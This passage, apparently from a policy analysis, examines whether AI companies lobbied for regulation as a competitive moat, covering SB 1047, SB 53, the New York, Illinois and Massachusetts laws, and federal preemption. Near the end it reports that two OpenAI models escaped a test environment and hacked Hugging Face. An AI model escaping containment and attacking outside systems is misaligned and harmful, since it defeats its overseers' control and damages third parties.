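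Enforcement could change the balance in either direction. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue and €15 million for a start-up with €10 million. The start-up's maximum exceeds its entire revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

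## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version the legislature passed set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties. It would have applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on the computing power for a single model, or more than $10 million on adapting such a model. The State Assembly passed it in late August by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

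No AI company sponsored the bill. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks; the youth organisation Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The sponsors' closest link to a developer was Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and also advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that Hendrycks gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. Philip Morris had helped to write the tobacco bills it supported, whereas most AI developers reacted to a text others had written. Their letters record the changes they wanted.

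### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set two conditions for a "covered model". Training had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If p is the price of one operation, the bill covered a model only when its training computation C satisfied

C > max(10²⁶, $100 million ÷ p).

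At a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the two conditions coincided. If the price halved, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a model, the bill required developers to protect it against theft and misuse, and to write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for dangerous abilities and what they would do about them. They also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under their control. They had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous, and show the state attorney general the full version on request.

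Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks or crimes by a largely autonomous model that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made this judgment itself, without needing anyone's permission, and had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release.

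The bill would have required each developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours, let employees and contractors warn the authorities about dangerous models, and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules for penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

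California's Government Operations Agency would have written rules for audits and adjusted the computing thresholds starting in 2027, but it could not have lowered the dollar thresholds. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve its rules. The bill gave the AI industry and the open-source community one seat each on the board, but barred all members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

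The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups cheap computing power if the legislature later funded it. A bill meant to protect leading developers would be unlikely to include a subsidy for their potential competitors, even an unfunded one.

### How the bill changed

An earlier version of the bill came closer to licensing. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) for a hearing on 18 June, a new Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors and collected fees from developers. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that this was not "a state-sponsored licensing regime". The state would indeed have issued no permits, but a compulsory certificate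 from a state-accredited auditor could have worked much like one. The final bill dropped the certificate but kept the audits and started them two years earlier.

The committee also removed an exemption for developers who certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that nobody could know this about a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed and applied the duties to every covered model.

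The amendments of August 2024 mostly loosened the bill's requirements. Legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency. Instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, developers would have to take "reasonable care", a standard courts use in negligence law. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* reported that executives would sign an ordinary statement of compliance instead of a certificate under penalty of perjury. The amendments also added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and removed the power to order a model's deletion.

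Legislators also deleted a section that would have helped small companies directly. It would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and prohibited anticompetitive conduct in granting access and setting prices.

On 19 August, several members of Congress acknowledged the improvements but wrote that the bill still had substantial problems (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

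### What the opponents asked for

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments, under the heading "OPPOSE". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that frontier models needed federal rules rather than a patchwork of state laws. He also said that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. He requested no amendments. The letter listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported and that, as Kwon described them, would not have obliged it to do anything. One backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing, and the third funded AI education.

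Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That was nearly right, since Kwon objected to enforcement by the attorney general and a state board, but not to the tests, the shutdown capability or the audits. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and said California would have no data-privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

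A company seeking a regulatory moat might also prefer federal law, because it would bind every American competitor. But the company would have to ask for strict federal rules. OpenAI asked for "a clear set of AI policies" without naming any duty they should impose, as the reputation explanation predicts.

Google and Meta had written to legislators earlier in the summer. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued in June that the bill would discourage the release of open models like the company's Llama. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations all objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of harmful uses. Google and Microsoft had made a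 similar argument in Brussels. Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised governments that they would test their models, and Wiener told reporters that the bill asked them to do this, according to the NZ Herald.

The trade associations wrote in stronger terms. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto the bill and complained of liability "regardless of culpability". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which mostly required reasonable care. NetChoice (2024) argued that the bill would impose real compliance costs to address theoretical catastrophic harms, and objected that a state agency could redefine which models were in scope.

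Other opponents spoke for small companies. Chamber of Progress (2024) warned in April that the bill would freeze model innovation. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said California should help small entrepreneurs and academics to dominate, "not big tech", as CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) reported with approval. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator, claiming that vague language could "kill California tech" and that developers might go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed the claim about jail. The bill's perjury clause applied to developers who lied about their models, and it was removed in August. So opponents were saying the bill would benefit large technology companies while Google, Meta and OpenAI were trying to stop it.

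Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed version of the argument. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments. He argued that the certification rules would hurt entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech", because large companies had "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to pay outside counsel.

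Ramaswamy was right about several flaws in the bill's text. As then worded, the shutdown duty applied to covered models outside the developer's control, and the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost. The August amendments fixed both problems, along with the perjury clause and the provision on deleting models.

Other claims in the letter were mistaken. Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, citing Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and Llama 3.1 used little more than a third of that. Ramaswamy also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the bill placed its duties on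 developers, and its definition of a developer excluded anyone whose fine-tuning stayed below 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The letter forecast that cheaper computing would soon bring many start-ups under the bill. But cheaper computing would also let developers do more training before reaching the bill's $100 million minimum. Some well-funded start-ups might still have crossed it. Several of the firm's own companies had raised well over $100 million to train models, though companies seldom spend all their capital on computing for one model.

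### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee under the heading "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", promising to support the bill only if legislators made all its amendments. In Anthropic's version, each large developer would design and publish its own protocol. The state would punish companies that had no protocol or lied about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

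| Anthropic's request | Lighter or heavier, and for whom | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Lighter for covered developers | Partly adopted: penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but court orders could enforce the whole bill |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the protocol in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Heavier for developers with weak protocols | Adopted |
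| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Lighter for covered developers | Partly adopted: another agency took over some of its powers |
| Let the state raise the coverage threshold, to narrow the bill further | Lighter for developers near the threshold | Partly adopted: the state could also lower the computing threshold |
| Delete the uniform-pricing rules | Lighter for developers and cloud companies, worse for small customers | Adopted |
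| Delete identity checks on cloud customers | Lighter for cloud companies and large customers | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Lighter for covered developers, worse for employees | Refused |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Lighter for developers and contractors | Refused |
| Demand less exact and reproducible testing | Lighter for covered developers | Largely refused |
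| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its assessment is complete | Lighter for developers and outside testers | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Lighter for executives of covered developers | Adopted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations, and a catch-all clause, from "critical harm" | Lighter for covered developers | Largely refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol in place of filing documents with the division | Less paperwork, more public disclosure | Largely adopted, with a copy for the attorney general |
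| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Mixed for fine-tuners | Partly adopted: a $10 million minimum beside the computing threshold |
| Replace the deletion of a model with secure storage | Lighter for covered developers | Deletion removed, secure storage not added |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | Lighter for covered developers | Refused |

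Nearly every change Anthropic requested made the bill less burdensome, usually for companies of its size, which fits a motive of avoiding costs. The request on liability does not fit that motive, because a company that only wanted to save money would be unlikely to have called shared responsibility for catastrophes the core of its proposal. Anthropic argued that developers can train a model to refuse destructive tasks, whereas a laptop manufacturer cannot prevent a terrorist from using a laptop.

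Anthropic asked for a power to raise the coverage threshold, which fits the moat hypothesis worse than any of its other requests. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have asked for a lower threshold.

Anthropic's proposal for fine-tuners is harder to classify. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the existing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations equaled $30 million. For a base model that cost $100 million, Anthropic's threshold would have been $10 million, so responsibility would have passed from the original developer to some mid-sized fine-tuners sooner. For more expensive models, or after a large fall in computing prices, Anthropic's threshold would have been more lenient toward fine-tuners. Legislators required fine-tuning to cross both the computing threshold and a $10 million threshold, which exempted more fine-tuners than either would have alone.

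Two requests do look commercially convenient. Anthropic wanted to remove the pricing section, which would have protected customers who lacked bargaining power. It said the section had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. Anthropic also objected to the identity checks, saying they duplicated federal requirements. The checks would have applied to cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which had invested $6 billion in Anthropic, according to The Nation (2024). Either reason could be sincere, but legislators kept the identity checks and, at Anthropic's request, dropped a small-business protection that would have restrained Anthropic itself.

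Anthropic's letter disappointed many safety advocates. The Nation reported that Wiener welcomed most of the company's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Anthropic's remaining concerns included the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

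Accounts of Anthropic's final position differ. Astral Codex Ten counted it as a supporter, while Maginative grouped it with Meta among companies worried about the bill. In its letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic was favourable rather than neutral, saying the bill was probably worth having, but it stopped short of an endorsement. The letter's subject line stated no position, unlike those of Anthropic's July letter and OpenAI's letter, and Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. If Anthropic had expected the bill to cripple its rivals, it would have had every reason to ask.

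Elon Musk endorsed the bill more plainly on X, and Astral Codex Ten lists xAI as a supporter too. The bill would have covered xAI if it trained models of the required size and cost. Musk had worried publicly about AI for years, so he may have supported the bill for safety reasons. He may also have had a commercial motive, since the bill would have burdened xAI's larger competitors, but in that case a late entrant would have been using regulation against the leaders.

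### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He did not adopt the opponents' main arguments.

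Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, and rejected the view that the state had no role where AI affected national security, which was close to the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He did not mention start-ups' legal costs or open-source software in his veto message. He did object that the bill left out small models. That objection ran counter to the moat argument, because meeting it would have put duties on small developers.

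In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener found it contradictory that Newsom thought the bill did both too little and too much, and noted that Newsom had offered none of this advice while there was time to change the text. Astral Codex Ten dismissed Newsom's stated reason and suggested that he was returning a favor to the investor Ron Conway, an ally and donor who had apparently lobbied against the bill. The suggestion is plausible but speculative. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is good evidence that much of the industry wanted the bill dead and tried to kill it, but little evidence that its lobbying caused the veto. Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener returned with a lighter bill, SB 53.

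### Would the bill have worked as a moat?

Many opponents of SB 1047 called it regulatory capture by large AI companies. Astral Codex Ten replied that opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta proved them "exactly wrong". That opposition is strong evidence about what the three companies wanted, though companies can feign opposition in public, as Philip Morris did on two early tobacco bills. Nobody has produced evidence that any of the three did so with SB 1047, and OpenAI declared its opposition a week before the Assembly voted, when it could do the bill the most damage.

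Whatever the companies wanted, the bill would not have required a start-up below its thresholds to write a safety protocol, pay an auditor or file a statement. It could have harmed such a start-up only indirectly, through the models the start-up built on. If the attorney general had persuaded a court to shut down a model, for instance, every business that used it through the developer would have lost access, though a business running its own downloaded copy of an open model could have kept using it.

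The bill required developers of open-weight models to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm, even though they could not see or recall those copies. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that anyone could guarantee this. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. Someone else could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of its original training, but its developer stayed responsible for changes that used up to nearly a third as much training as the original. A cautious company might keep its best models closed in response. Small firms would then lose free models, and companies selling access to closed models would gain customers.

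The final text reduced this danger but did not remove it. The shutdown duty no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control, and the developer was not responsible for harm to which its model had not materially contributed. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That may have been a drafting error, and the developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications. The open models that start-ups were using in 2024 fell below the threshold, so the loss would have come with later, larger ones. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that the bill would let foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, overtake American models within a year. He already ranked three Chinese models among the six best.

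The open-weight objection is right that the bill could have helped OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the expense of small firms. But the direct burden would have fallen on Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though they knew that rules on open weights would hurt Meta more than them.

Large developers had reason to oppose SB 1047 because it exposed them to liability without offering a licence they could show to courts and customers as evidence that the state had accepted their models. A good safety protocol was "relevant but not conclusive" evidence of reasonable care, and every other law continued to apply. Large companies had tried in Brussels to leave the duties with the businesses that used their models, but SB 1047 voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to customers in return for access. Liability can still favour rich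 companies, which can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a newcomer. But a company with few assets has less to lose in court, and the bill's penalties rose with the cost of training, so the largest developers faced the largest potential sums.

The bill might have worked better as a moat between large developers. A court could consider whether a company's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models when judging reasonable care. The companies with the most thorough safety programmes would in effect have set the standard for the others. Amodei praised the bill for requiring protocols across the industry and pointed out that some companies still had none. This is close to the strategy the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues.

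However, Anthropic wanted developers to decide the contents of their own protocols, which would have made a basic one easy to write. OpenAI and Google already had protocols, and Magic, a much smaller developer, had published one, so all three would have shared any advantage. OpenAI and Google still judged that the bill would burden them more than it was worth, while Anthropic disagreed but was not certain.

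## State transparency laws of 2025 and 2026

The working group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing California's SB 1047 published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the three laws together "essentially a national framework".

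The laws mainly require the largest developers to write, publish and follow safety plans, which most of those developers had already promised to do. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". A company that supports such a law gives up little, so almost any motive could explain its support. Its position on costlier clauses, such as audits, large fines and liability, is better evidence of its motives.

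### What the laws require

SB 53 has two levels of duty. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a "transparency report" when it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework. But according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, the bill set no standard for what a framework must contain and only required a developer to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

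Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Developers that also exceed the revenue threshold must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Illinois law has similar protections.

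| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

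The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that could face them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. SB 1047's penalty limits started at about $10 million.

The second threshold counts revenue, not investment, so a start-up could raise billions and train an enormous model but, until it had customers, face only the lighter duties: the basic report, incident reports and the ban on retaliation. Leading developers have the most reason to fear this kind of rival, so a law designed to keep rivals out would probably not exempt it from the heavier duties.

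### How California's bill became lighter

In July 2025 the Assembly committee was planning a stricter law than the one Newsom signed. It added a revenue threshold of $100 million and yearly audits, which would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Anthropic had used the same $100 million figure that month in its own proposal for a transparency law.

The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the threshold had risen to $500 million by 2 September. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more concessions. Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed the audits, and taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

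Winshell (2025) says in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. That may well be right, although Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous attempt. If the public needed the stricter version, this was what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The higher revenue threshold freed mid-sized developers from the main duties, so this was not moat-building.

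Anthropic's original threshold of $100 million slightly supports the moat hypothesis, because it would have covered more of the company's mid-sized rivals. But Anthropic still endorsed the bill on 8 September, after the threshold had gone up.

### What the companies said about SB 53

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among those companies. Anthropic thus in effect conceded that the law would cost it little. The three competitors' similar programmes also limit any advantage the law would give Anthropic over them.

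Anthropic argued mainly that, without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete with one another. A law that stops rivals from dropping their programmes commercially benefits a company that sincerely wants to keep its own. It protects that company from being undercut by other large developers, which is different from keeping newcomers out, and Anthropic praised the bill for exempting start-ups.

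Anthropic also wanted the law to go further. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about developers' tests, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. A lower threshold could cover smaller developers, so the warning is consistent with a desire to keep rivals out as well as with concern for safety. However, Anthropic called the existing threshold acceptable and did not propose a new number.

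Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company "lobbied against" the bill. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, counts it among the laws that the company "has supported".

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models, so the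 proposal would have left it with almost nothing further to do in California. Federal tests also do not replace a state's whistleblower rules or incident reports to state officials. In substance, OpenAI opposed the bill as it then stood while avoiding a public fight with the bill's author.

OpenAI's letter fits cost avoidance best. Meta could have avoided any disadvantage from the proposal by making a federal agreement. Without one, it would have faced the California rules that OpenAI escaped, because it had refused to sign the Code weeks earlier. Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," OpenAI (2025) explained in a post about the letter. OpenAI was using the critics' own argument about compliance costs to ask for less regulation.

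Meta said little about the bill until the legislature had passed it and its text could no longer change. Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan then told TechCrunch, for its September 2025 interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, that the bill was a step in the right direction with room for improvement.

### Trade associations

Much of the opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. CCIA represents Amazon, Google and Meta, so an association that Meta helps to fund was asking for changes while Meta itself stayed quiet.

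Trade associations also opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The opponents included CCIA, Tech:NYC, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs. A company can resist a bill through an association without signing a letter itself, a pattern that Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described in early 2024. An association's position still doesn't show what any one member wanted, because members disagree and staff have their own reasons to appear active. But in these fights the associations consistently pushed for lighter rules, and none of them is on record asking a legislature to cover more companies.

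### New York's law before and after negotiation

The version of the RAISE Act that reached Governor Kathy Hochul was tougher than SB 53. It required incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Anthropic took no official position on the bill, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticised it on X in June 2025 as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. This criticism was odd because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. It was also the opposite of what the moat hypothesis predicts. Clark may have misread the bill, or he may have expected people to sympathise more with small companies than with Anthropic over a possible $10 million fine.

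Hochul negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the law in December. The changes cut the penalties by 90% and matched the coverage threshold to California's. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says an audit requirement was also removed after talks "featuring heavy industry influence". But the Springfield Business Journal reports that New York asked for a single audit when a developer first became large enough to be covered. On either account, New York does not require annual audits.

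Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final law, but their attitude changed after the text was revised, so their support is poor evidence that either had come to favor strict rules. The law closely resembled one they already had to obey in California, and following the same rules in a second state adds little cost. A wish to limit how strict state laws become would explain their support, because each state that copies the mild version makes it harder for the next to go further. A wish to avoid different paperwork in each state would also explain it.

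### Audits and liability in Illinois

SB 315 was the first of these laws to add a substantial new cost. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The rest of the law takes effect in 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic says it was the first developer to do so. The Daily Herald reported that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

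In committee in May 2026, TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, objected that the state would be asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. She had a point, because an auditor who checks a company against its own plan has no outside standard to apply. A company can also pass more easily if its plan is vague. The leading developers still broke with the associations and accepted the audits, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to avoid costs.

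OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill that would have let developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. An audit has a predictable cost, whereas a lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt a company. A developer that accepts audits but seeks protection from such lawsuits is limiting its worst losses, as the ceiling explanation predicts. Less liability would also have made a moat easier to profit from. But SB 315 gave OpenAI almost no advantage over start-ups, because it requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

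### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The incident did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

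This position fits the moat hypothesis better than any of OpenAI's other positions on state law. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research. Because it had already done the work and accepted the delays, it had a commercial reason to want competitors to do the same. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a moat against "smaller upstarts", though he added that the protections might also be necessary.

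For Kimura's argument to hold, California would have to apply the new duties to smaller companies, and OpenAI did not ask for that. Three weeks later Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. The companies that would have to catch up are therefore Google, Anthropic, Meta and others of their size. OpenAI could gain an advantage over them, but that would depend on how far their monitoring lagged behind its own, and nobody has published a comparison.

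Reputation explains OpenAI's request at least as well. The company made it a month after an embarrassing failure, and asking for a law against such failures makes a company look responsible. But if reputation were the motive, we would expect vague praise, and OpenAI named particular duties. It may also have been frightened by what its models had done. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered several other California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. On 9 September, the company endorsed four that had already passed the legislature, including one on standards for AI auditors.

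### The Massachusetts bill

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with AI requirements that went well beyond what any developer was already doing. The bill would require independent evaluators to examine the most capable models at least every 120 days and judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The evaluators would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

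Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. He argued that the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. In letters to lawmakers, OpenAI proposed a requirement like the Illinois one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

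Lehane's claim that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in Massachusetts is true but incomplete. The Senate text includes both a yearly compliance audit and the frequent evaluations, and OpenAI accepted only the audit. Fowler's objection about delay may be sound, but OpenAI still recommended an existing, milder law in place of a stricter one, as the ceiling explanation predicts. A company that hoped to burden its rivals with compliance work would have had little reason to object to the evaluations.

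Anthropic's support is harder to explain as an inexpensive way to gain a good reputation, since the evaluations would cost it money every four months and might produce embarrassing public findings. It is also a large change from 2024, when Anthropic asked California for less specific testing rules. The safety-motive explanation fits this best. Anthropic may also expect to do better in such evaluations than OpenAI and Google, in which case the bill would give it an advantage over them, though not over start-ups. A letter or draft amendment in which Anthropic tried to widen the bill's coverage would strengthen the moat explanation considerably, but none has come to light.

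Its support has also not burdened it yet, because the bill has not become law. The House version has no AI provisions, and the two chambers were still negotiating on 3 December (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill dies if they do not agree by 5 January, when the session ends.

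## The 2025 campaign to block state AI laws

While California and New York were writing their transparency laws, several of the companies those laws would cover were asking the federal government to stop states from regulating AI. This campaign is the sharpest test of the moat hypothesis, because a company cannot use compliance costs to weaken its rivals if it has helped to abolish the law that imposes them. A strict national law could impose similar costs, but for most of 2025 the companies asked for very little to replace the state rules.

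### What the companies told the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned "AI Action Plan". President Trump had already revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, and officials said the new plan should prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Companies knew the officials wanted less regulation, so they may have played down any rules they would have accepted.

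OpenAI (2025) put preemption first among its proposals. Chris Lehane, who signed the submission, suggested that AI companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they knew about their models' abilities and risks. In return, they would get relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a regulation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

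This offer looks a little like a moat in one respect, because it would have protected only participants. A start-up without staff to deal with federal agencies might have remained under state law while OpenAI escaped it. But OpenAI proposed to admit start-ups and to create a "sandbox" (a protected space for testing products) especially for them. Participants would also have taken on no binding duties. Lehane's letter to Newsom that August took the same approach, asking California to accept federal agreements in place of its own rules.

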